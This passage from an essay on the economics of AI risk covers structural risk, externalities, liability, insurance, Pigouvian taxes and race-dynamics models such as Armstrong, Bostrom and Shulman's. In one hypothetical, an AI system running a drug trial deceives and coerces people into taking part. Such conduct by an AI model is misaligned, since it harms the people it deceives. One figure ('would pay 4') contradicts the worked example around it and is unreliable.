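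In Google DeepMind's paper, Shah and colleagues treat structural risks as a separate area and describe them in two ways. Besides giving the counterfactual definition, they say that structural risks are harms that no human or AI system intends, and that the causes develop slowly enough for people to have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. They use this time scale to distinguish structural risks from mistakes, which come from a short sequence of outputs. The banks are therefore a borderline case. The crash is over in minutes, but the banks may have spent years adopting the model, so whether the crash counts as a structural risk depends on which of the two we treat as the cause.

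The paper's examples are broader than either definition. One is people neglecting real relationships for AI companions, which a person can avoid by behaving differently. Another is AI upsetting the balance of power by making deniable attacks easier, although somebody intends each attack. Shah and colleagues set the area aside partly because people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution. They add that technical work can still help. If developers learn to train models to follow loosely worded aims, governments can write loosely worded rules and expect models to follow them.

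Other papers give developers a larger role. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists structural risks alongside accidents and misuse, and says organizations that develop or deploy AI need to manage all three. Both positions are partly right for the twenty banks, because a bank can test how its model behaves when many others sell but can't make the other banks change their models.

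Kilian asks what drives structural risks in order to find places to intervene. He names three drivers (trust, power and incentives) and traces each from individuals and organizations up to states and the world. For example, US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China grew out of distrust between the two countries. Kilian argues that the restrictions also created a black market in chips and sped up China's own chipmaking, which gives both governments further reasons to compete. His scheme is useful for following such a chain from one level to the next, but its categories overlap. When market pressure leads a company to skip safety standards, he classifies this under trust, though it seems at least as much a matter of incentives.

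### Competition as an amplifier

Grey and Segerie list three causes of risk: misuse, misaligned AI systems and the systemic effects described above. They treat race dynamics as an "amplifier" that makes all three more likely and more severe, rather than as a fourth cause. A hurried developer may release a dangerous capability before securing it against criminals, or cut short research that would have revealed a system's bad aims. Society also has less time to adapt before it depends on the technology.

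Competition can be an important source of risk even when it only amplifies a danger that already exists. Suppose that one in fifty new AI systems has a dangerous flaw, and that thorough testing catches half of these flaws. A developer who tests thoroughly then releases a dangerous system one time in a hundred, while a developer who skips the tests to win a race does so one time in fifty. The race doubles the risk and so accounts for half of the resulting danger, even though it didn't create the flaws and skipping the tests would do no harm without them.

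This fits well with Clarke and Whittlestone's idea of structure as a perspective, because one can ask how much competition adds to any risk. But the perspective also covers how AI changes people's incentives. In the missile submarine example, the danger comes from the rivalry together with the new technology, with no flaw or crime for the rivalry to amplify.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list competitive deployment among the mechanisms that can start a catastrophe, along with misaligned AI, harmful use and organizational failure. They also require separate evidence for each later step, from the first failure to permanent ruin. Neither they nor Grey and Segerie measure how much harm competition causes, so whether competition is called a "cause" or an "amplifier" depends on how each pair divides the chain of events.

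Grey and Segerie's own example comes from finance. Trading firms gained so much from speed that they adopted automated trading before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices move too fast). This contributed to sudden crashes. In the case of the twenty banks, whether competition was an amplifier or a cause depends on why they all bought the same model. If each bank would have bought it anyway because it was the best available, competition at most brought the crash forward. If they bought it only because they feared falling behind one another, the crash would not have happened without competition.

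## Externalities: when developers do not bear the cost of harm

A company may take too little care even without competitors if other people bear most of the harm when something goes wrong. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, while the people downstream get dirty water. Externalities can also be good, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard for free.

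AI systems that act for their owners can affect many outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose order for supplies may cost a rival some revenue and, if the supplies matter for safety, may also put workers at risk. Neither the rival nor the workers agreed to let the agent act, but the difference between the two effects matters for policy.

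### Direct effects and effects through prices

The danger to the workers is a technological externality, meaning a direct effect on someone's wellbeing or production. The term doesn't imply advanced technology, and the dirty river is a standard example. The rival's lost revenue is a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches people through prices and sales. In a well-functioning market, one person's pecuniary loss is usually another's gain, so the loss doesn't show that anything was wasted.

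Job loss is the most familiar pecuniary externality of AI. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and could earn $60 in the same time by teaching. An AI service then translates the document for $10, which is also its production cost. The customer saves $90. The translator switches to teaching and loses $40, so together they are $50 better off. Charging the developer for the translator's loss, as if it were pollution, could keep a useful service off the market.

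The translator is still worse off, and customers seldom share their savings with the people they stop hiring. A translator who can't find any other work loses the full $100, which is more than the customer gains. Pecuniary effects can also do wider damage when people can't insure themselves or borrow. The twenty banks that used one trading model hurt each other only through the price of their shares, and this still caused a crash.

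Fraud also transfers money from one person to another, but it is a technological externality. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to pose as a victim's daughter and obtains $5,000, the victim hasn't agreed to a trade, and the transfer isn't caused by a change in prices. The fraud also uses up real resources, including the fraudster's time and the extra checks that banks introduce. The fraudster is the immediate cause, but the developer's choice of safeguards affects how often such frauds succeed, and the developer bears almost none of the loss.

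A catastrophe is also an externality. If an AI system shut down a power grid, hospital patients who had never used AI might die. The main difference from the fraud is size, which matters because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

### When a developer takes too little care

Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*. A developer that considers only its own money will buy the measure if *c* is less than *d* times the developer's own loss in a disaster. Society benefits if *c* is less than *d* times the total loss to everyone. If the cost lies between these two amounts, the developer skips a measure that would benefit society.

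For example, a developer can spend $10 million to cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would do $10 billion of damage, but the developer can lose at most $500 million, because that is all it owns. The developer's expected gain is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, while society's is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The developer therefore doesn't spend the $10 million, although doing so would save other people far more.

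The developer in this example knows the odds and would pay 4 for the same measure, so it isn't reckless. It also has no rival, so the limit on its own losses is enough to explain its choice.

Executives also live in the world that their products might damage, which gives them some further reason to be careful. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this with one developer and many households. The harm to each household grows with the number of people who use the system. In one version, the developer suffers as much harm as a single household, so with a million households it takes into account only about a millionth of the total. A disaster that would kill the developer along with everyone else is a powerful deterrent, but the deterrent doesn't grow with the number of other people who would die.

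Harm to users differs from external harm because buyers who expect it pay less for the product, which gives the developer a reason to make it safer. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this incentive disappears when buyers overlook the harm, as students may do if a chatbot gradually weakens their memory. The developer can then charge full price. In the model, the developer's choices end up even further from what would be best for society than with external harm alone.

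The model also predicts that developers will sometimes test a system on a small group without any law requiring it. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found this implausible. They now point to Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. This is good evidence that a developer can have its own reasons for caution. It doesn't show that those reasons are strong enough, because the unregulated developer in the model also tests when the risks look serious, but on more people than would be best for society.

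Reducing existential risk from AI may be worth a great deal to society. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from estimates of what people will pay to avoid danger. These imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

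### Harms that are hard to charge to anyone

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. They expect companies to have weaker reasons to prevent a harm when it is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Their example is a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. They add that competition can make caution more expensive, and that harms may cross borders, so the country where people suffer may have no authority over the developer.

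Bengio and colleagues are cautious about how well existing law makes developers bear the cost of harm. Victims can already sue AI companies, but much of the information about how companies manage risk isn't public, which makes it harder to link an injury to a particular design choice. Several companies may also have contributed to the injury, including the one that trained the model, the one that built an application on it and the one that deployed the application. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how far spending on safety falls short, so their analysis is better evidence that there is a shortfall than of its size.

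Companies that use AI face a similar gap between private and social costs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy when hackers might take control of it. A hijacked agent with access to many systems can harm customers, business partners and critical infrastructure. Because the firm doesn't bear all of these losses, it may deploy more AI than is best for society. Restricting deployment is one remedy, but the model also gives reason to look for ways to make each breach less damaging.

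### Liability

Governments can make developers bear more of the cost of harm through liability, compulsory insurance or taxes. They can also require the safety measure. The table applies these remedies to the developer that owns 500 and could spend 10 on safety.

| Rule | Developer's gain from the safety measure | Does it spend 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, developer owns 500 | 5 | No |
| Full liability, developer owns 1,000 | 10 | It breaks even |
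| Full liability, developer owns 10,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Insurance for the remaining 9,500, cheaper for safer developers | 100 | Yes |
| Insurance for the remaining 9,500, same price for everyone | 5 | No |
| Tax equal to the expected uncompensated harm | 100 | Yes |
| Law that requires the measure | Avoids a penalty | Yes, if the state enforces it |

Liability makes a developer compensate victims after harm occurs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it suits AI better than a tax. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much each tonne adds to climate change, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil expects that with AI it will be hard to tell in advance how much danger a laboratory's decision adds, but that people will often be able to trace an injury to a specific system and its makers.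 Tracing requires evidence, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping a record that connects an agent's actions to the decisions behind them.

Whether a developer pays for harm also depends on what the victim has to prove. Under negligence, the usual American rule, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that this is difficult because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't count a decision not to build the system as one. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Weil thinks this would also encourage companies to look for new safety methods, because following established practice would no longer protect them from liability.

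A developer can weaken either rule by contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), a proposal for American states, objects that developers pass their liability on to business customers who have little ability to test the models. If those customers could judge the danger and pay for the damage, they would offer less for a risky model, and the developer would still have a reason to improve it. Since they often can't, the bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. This gives victims more information but doesn't make developers responsible for more of the damage.

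Even a perfect liability rule has no effect on the developer in the example, because it owns only 500 and can lose no more than that, whether a court orders it to pay 10,000 or a million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Spending 10 to remove one percentage point of risk reduces its expected loss by only 5. It would need to own at least 1,000 for the spending to make financial sense.

The richest AI companies could pay for the harm from all but the largest disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have needed new money from investors, who might have refused. These judgments rest on accounts from mid-2025,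 and the leading start-ups have since grown much larger. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, had expected developers' inability to pay to be the main problem, but concluded that other distortions, including competition for market share, mattered more.

Most of these companies could not pay for $1 trillion of damage. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for such disasters before they happen, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when too few people volunteer, deceives and coerces others into taking part. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

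The idea could also work for the developer that owns 500. Suppose that after a near miss a court charges the developer the expected damage from the disaster, which is 200 if it skipped the safety measure and 100 if it took it. The developer can afford either amount. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the measure saves an average of 10 in punitive damages. Together with the original saving of 5, this makes the measure worth buying. If the chance is only 2%, the total saving is 7, and the developer still skips the measure. A court could charge more to make up for the rarity of near misses, but it could never collect more than the 500 the developer owns.

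Weil accepts that his proposal fails if disasters come without warning. He also takes seriously the objection that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the large danger in place. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A jury would find it hard to estimate either this or the 0.2%. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before anyone has seen how the system fails.

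The approach also faces considerable legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the actual harm. The drug-trial award would be 200 times the compensation. Courts also have no precedent for basing such an award on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. He still favored the approach in a February 2026 talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

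If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore suggests tying the penalty to an earlier act, such as releasing a highly capable system without independent safety certification. In its model, a larger penalty raises the reward a company must expect before it will risk releasing the system. This form of liability resembles safety regulation because the company pays for breaking a rule whether or not anyone gets hurt.

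Other harms are hard to bring to court. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) mentions election interference, where no single victim can easily show a loss, and cases where one company's disclosures lead another to rush. Strict rules in one country might also drive developers elsewhere, and the threat of paying damages has little influence on government officials, who respond more to political pressure.

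### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance makes more money available for compensation than a developer could pay itself. Suppose the law requires the developer in the example to insure the 9,500 that it can't pay. If it takes the safety measure, the insurer's expected payout falls by 95, and competition between insurers should lower the premium by about as much. Including the 5 that the measure already saved it, the developer now saves about 100 by spending 10.

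This depends on the insurer knowing whether the developer took the measure. If it doesn't know, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer gains only 5 from the measure. If the policy also covered the first 500, the developer would gain nothing, because it would lose nothing in a disaster. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, leaving them to bear part of each loss and refusing to cover careless ones. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

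Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough money for the developer to insure itself. One advantage is that an insurer may be less optimistic than a founder about the model's safety.

Insurers would need to want the business, however. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives two reasons why they currently can't offer liability cover for extreme AI catastrophes. They have no stable record of past losses to price from, and one catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer owns. The article suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a return but can lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves much of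 the economy uninsured against them. He proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, which would lead the major developers to form or use a specialized insurer. To keep that insurer independent, a developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommended that AI developers, like the operators of nuclear plants, should be strictly liable up to a limit and carry compulsory insurance. Weil objects to the limit because the public would bear the damage above it. He thinks this may be acceptable for nuclear plants, since engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. The effect of a limit depends on its level. In the example, a limit of 500 would change nothing, but a limit of 2,000 would make the safety measure worthwhile, even though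 most of the damage would remain uncompensated.

Another proposal, from an article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make frontier companies jointly responsible for any catastrophic damage that the company at fault can't pay for. Suppose nine other developers, each also worth 500, would have to cover 4,500 of the damage. The safety measure would then save them a total of 45 on average. The company taking the measure would still gain only 5, so the scheme relies on the other nine to put pressure on it or pay the 10 themselves. A version of the proposal published in Lawfare predicts that companies would watch one another for this reason.

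Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay, directly or indirectly, to insure against injury. If the increase exceeds the value of the added safety, strict liability leaves them worse off.

### Taxes and approval before release

A government can tax a developer before any harm occurs. Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the example, the expected uncompensated harm is 190 without the safety measure and 95 with it, so taking the measure cuts the tax bill by 95. The developer can pay the tax out of its 500, which avoids bankruptcy.

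But the government would have to know these probabilities and see which measures the developer had taken. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that such taxes work badly when officials can't estimate the social cost or account for everything that affects it. A flat tax of 190 on every model would discourage some releases but wouldn't reward developers for making a release safer. Governments can also tax AI just to raise money for dealing with the harm, but this leaves developers' incentives largely unchanged.

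Guerreiro and colleagues identify another problem that also applies to liability. Suppose the developer can pay for all 10,000 of damage but believes that the measure lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 1. The developer then expects the measure to save it 5, so it refuses to spend 10. A government could correct for this optimism by setting a higher tax in advance if it knew what the developer believed. But if the government asks, the developer has a reason to sound more worried than it is, because pessimistic developers would be taxed less.

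In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, compulsory testing followed by official approval solves the problem. The regulator first limits the system to a certain number of users, then uses the results to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. The outcome no longer depends on the developer's opinion or wealth. This result depends partly on measuring social welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator were too fearful and the developer were right, the same procedure would keep a useful system from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies may influence regulators and that compliance costs could hold back innovation.

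Other researchers see roles for both courts and regulators. In the *Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can deal efficiently with ordinary losses, but that regulation can do better when research could specifically reduce an extreme risk. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that regulation is urgently needed before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate their models. Weil expects regulators to have less technical knowledge than the companies. He thinks they can enforce precautions that experts already understand, but doubts they can make companies discover better ones.

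### The benefits that fall on other people

AI also creates benefits that developers can't charge for. If a model helps chemists find a cheap new medicine, most of the value may go to patients, who lose out if the model is delayed. The cost of a safety measure should include such losses. Suppose the measure in the example also delays a system by three months, and the public loses 150 in benefits. The total cost is then 160 against a gain of 100, so society is better off without the measure, even though the developer ignored most of the danger when it refused.

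Liability could make this problem worse. A system might earn its developer 50, bring other people 250 in benefits and do them 100 in expected harm. Society gains 200 if the developer releases it, but a developer that must pay for all the harm expects to lose 50, so it keeps the system off the market. Some evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits holds back new products. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The size of that fall is a reason to take this objection to liability seriously, although fewer patents don't necessarily mean worse treatment.

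Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of slightly more than 50 would persuade the developer to release the useful system, and the developer would still have to pay for any harm. Excusing the developer from liability would also lead to release, but would remove its reason to make the system safer. Weil's answer is good if governments can tell which systems deserve support. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, whose benefits may come from uses nobody has thought of yet.

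Developers undersupply safety research because when one company finds a better way to control its models, others can copy it without paying. Weil regards this as a separate market failure that liability can't correct, and recommends public subsidies and prizes. More such spending could reduce the risk without delaying any product.

Whether slowing the spread of AI is worthwhile also depends on how people learn about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that when a technology may prove harmful and society learns about the risk over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In the version published in 2024, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A single rule for every industry generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case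 for slowing down AI* reported that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favored combining a tax with restrictions in particular sectors.

Gans assumes instead that people learn about the harms by using the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, this can justify faster adoption as long as people can reverse that adoption. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of AI system each economic model describes. A company can withdraw a chatbot that turns out to give bad medical advice, but it can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have already copied to their own computers.

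## Why competition can lower safety

The developer that refused to spend 10 on safety had no rival. It took too little care because most of the damage would have fallen on other people. Competition adds another reason to take too little care, since a careful developer may lose the prize to a faster one. Researchers speak of race dynamics when the reward for being first gives each developer a reason to trade safety for speed. This can happen even if every developer knows it would suffer badly in a disaster.

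### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are competing to release the first AI system of a very profitable kind, and each can work carefully or fast. A careful developer never causes a disaster. A fast one always beats a careful rival, but its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner releases a system. The winner gains 100 if no disaster happens, but if one does, each developer loses *L*, whoever caused it.

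If both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one is fast, it gets the prize 80% of the time and can expect 80 − 0.2*L*, while its careful rival can expect −0.2*L*. If both are fast, they split the expected 80, so each can expect 40 − 0.2*L*. The table shows Developer A's results when *L* is 100. Developer B's results are the same with the roles swapped.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
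| **A is careful** | 50 | −20 |
| **A is fast** | 60 | 20 |

Developer A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 60 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 20 instead of −20 against a fast one. The same is true of B, so both are fast and expect 20 each, although they would each get 50 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the hockey players without helmets. The two developers could escape it by signing a contract that a court would enforce, which is why *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the difficulty of enforcement as a separate condition for such a trap to last.

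The size of the loss from a disaster, *L*, affects A's choice only if its rival is careful. In that case, being fast adds 30 to A's expected prize and 0.2*L* to its expected losses, so a large enough *L* would make A careful too. If the rival is fast, the chance of disaster is 20% whatever A does, so A expects −0.2*L* if it is careful and 40 − 0.2*L* if it is fast. Being fast is then better by 40, however large *L* is.

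### When the cost of a disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its theory of the race to artificial general intelligence on the fact that a shared disaster loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. In the simplest version, one player leads by deploying a system and takes the whole prize, while the other follows and gets nothing. The system is worth *V*, costs *I* to build and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each player loses *D*. The leader therefore expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so a player would rather lead than follow whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

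A player with no rival would deploy only if π*V* also covered the expected loss from a disaster. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. A player with a rival deploys once the system is worth more than 10, but deployment brings an expected gain only above 35. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". In this region, a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse. If *D* doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 60 and the lower one stays at 10, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

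The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that holds back from a first strike can normally expect to avoid the war, so it has more reason to hold back when the war would be more destructive. In the race to deploy AI, holding back protects nobody if the rival deploys anyway.

Much depends on that "if", because the paper deals with a race already under way and treats the rival's deployment as the default. It compares leading with following, but never with both developers waiting, so it considers only the right-hand column of the two-developer game. That may be the correct column for a developer whose rival is about to launch, but it is less obviously correct years earlier, when each developer's plans still depend on what it expects the other to do.

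The cancellation also requires the two systems to be equally dangerous. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If *D* is 100, letting the rival win adds 10 to the expected damage. The paper calls this extra reason to hurry a "saviour premium" and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that they are the safest. The premium grows with *D*, so people who are very afraid of a disaster and distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to race. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival win, though examples of this are harder to find.

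Another assumption is that there can be only one catastrophe, and that a second fast developer doesn't make it more likely. This holds in the two-developer game because the loser never releases anything. If both fast developers released their systems, each with an independent 20% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk would be 36%. A developer facing a fast rival would then expect 32 − 0.36*L* from being fast and −0.2*L* from being careful, so it would do better to be careful if *L* was above 200. Many of the harms feared from AI, such as help with cyberattacks, could come from any of several companies' systems, so for these harms the cancellation is at best approximate.

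The incentive to hurry also depends on there being a single prize. If the winner had to give half of it to the loser, a developer that was fast against a careful rival would expect 40 − 0.2*L*, which is less than the 50 it could have by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would expect the same amount whether it was fast or careful, so neither developer would have a reason to hurry. The paper reaches the same result and recommends agreements to share the profits of advanced AI. But its assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and in most markets the second company to launch a product still finds customers.

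### Racing to the precipice

Real developers have more options than complete care or a 20% risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any level of safety. The model has shaped much of the later work on AI races.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, the gaps in capability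 are usually too big for a team to change who wins by cutting safety.

Suppose at first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. On the other hand, its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

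*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The risk therefore grows with the number of teams. A team with one rival wins half the time, so it often suffers the consequences of its own shortcuts. With nine rivals, it wins only a tenth of the time, so the precautions it drops would rarely have made any difference to it, but dropping them is still as likely to move it ahead of a rival.

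Enmity also raises the risk, and it can represent the cost of a disaster. In the two-developer game, winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing and a disaster costs *L*. When *L* is 100, losing lies halfway between a disaster and winning, so the enmity is 0.5. When *L* is 300, losing lies three-quarters of the way from a disaster to winning, so the enmity falls to 0.25. Since lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, a costlier disaster makes the teams more careful. The cost no longer cancels out, because a team that cuts its precautions makes a disaster more likely in every case where it would have won anyway. The cost therefore cancels out only if the rivals share the catastrophe and also run the same risk whichever of them wins.

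In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) say their model improves on earlier work by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. As the conversion shows, Armstrong and colleagues' model can express this with an enmity below 0.5. A more important difference is that Roussel and colleagues give states only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They argue that governments decide this way. If so, the smooth adjustments in *Racing to the Precipice*, where every team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others, describe companies better than states.

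### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn either its own capability only (private information) or every team's capability (public information). The table applies their formulas to races in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk with no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
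| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams take every precaution when they know neither their own ability nor each other's, but they run up to a 42% risk of disaster when they know both. Under private information, where each team knows only its own ability, the danger comes from weak teams. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so its lack of precautions seldom does any harm, and it cuts them heavily. Occasionally all its rivals are even weaker, and it wins with a dangerous system.

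Under public information, close races are the dangerous ones. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leading team is 0.3 more capable than the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below 0.3. Winning with a safety level of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and the runner-up values that success at 0.5. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain if the leader were any safer. So the leader accepts a 40% chance of disaster to stay in front. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, so at this level of enmity a gap of 0.5 or more would let it be completely safe.

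Ignorance helps because a team that can't tell whether it is weak, or whether a rival is close behind, has to choose one level of caution for every situation. But more information and more teams don't always raise the risk, as the usual summary of the result suggests they do. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% under private information but 42% under public information, so revealing every team's abilities would make the race safer. With the same enmity and a μ of 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk under private information from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

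Later work suggests that the warning about information applies less widely than it first seemed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information, except when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins. Its result on information may therefore have little bearing on competition between companies, where a slightly better product often doesn't drive out the others.

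The formula for the score, *c* − *s*, is also open to criticism. It assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by as much as a unit of capability raises it, but some safety work makes a product better. A model that reliably does what its users ask is less likely to cause accidents and also easier to sell. Dafoe answers this objection by using the word "safety" only for the part that doesn't help a developer win, since competition will supply the rest. With that definition the models' logic holds, but we can't use them to estimate how much of a real company's safety work is at risk.

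### Effort that only moves the prize

Dafoe also argues that competitors collectively put too much effort into winning, even when no shared catastrophe is at stake. Whatever a competitor does to raise its own chance of winning lowers someone else's, but the competitor considers only its own gain.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend 5, each has an even chance and can expect 45 after costs. If one raises its spending to 15, its chance rises to 75% and it can expect 60. Its gain of 25 in expected prize money comes entirely from its rival, so together they are worse off by the extra 10 spent. The rival now has a reason to respond, and only when each spends 25 can neither gain by changing its spending. Each then has an even chance again, but can expect 25 instead of 45.

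The same reasoning applies when developers give up safety instead of money. They may each accept more danger to themselves and end up worse off, with the same odds of winning as before. Dafoe measures competitive pressure by how much a little extra effort improves a competitor's chance of winning. Extra effort makes no difference in a lottery, so nobody has a reason to make it. It also makes little difference to a competitor that is hopelessly behind or safely ahead. The pressure is greatest when competitors are level and effort reliably improves performance.

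This externality harms the losing developer only by taking away a prize it wanted, unlike pollution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both kinds of externality. Three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes their systems more capable. Faster capability research brings the prize closer but makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Each laboratory considers its own possible loss but not the losses of the other two. Arriving before the others also improves its chance of winning the prize. Gan then removes each effect from the model in turn.

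| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm its research may do to the other two | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three, chosen to maximize their joint profit | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest for the prize and laboratories' disregard for part of the harm make each other worse, so removing either one prevents much of the danger. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm is more tempted by every advantage of speed, including the chance to take the prize from its rivals. The share of the danger attributed to each effect therefore depends on which we remove first. The contest seems to explain 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if we remove it first, but only 39% if we remove the ignored harm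 first.

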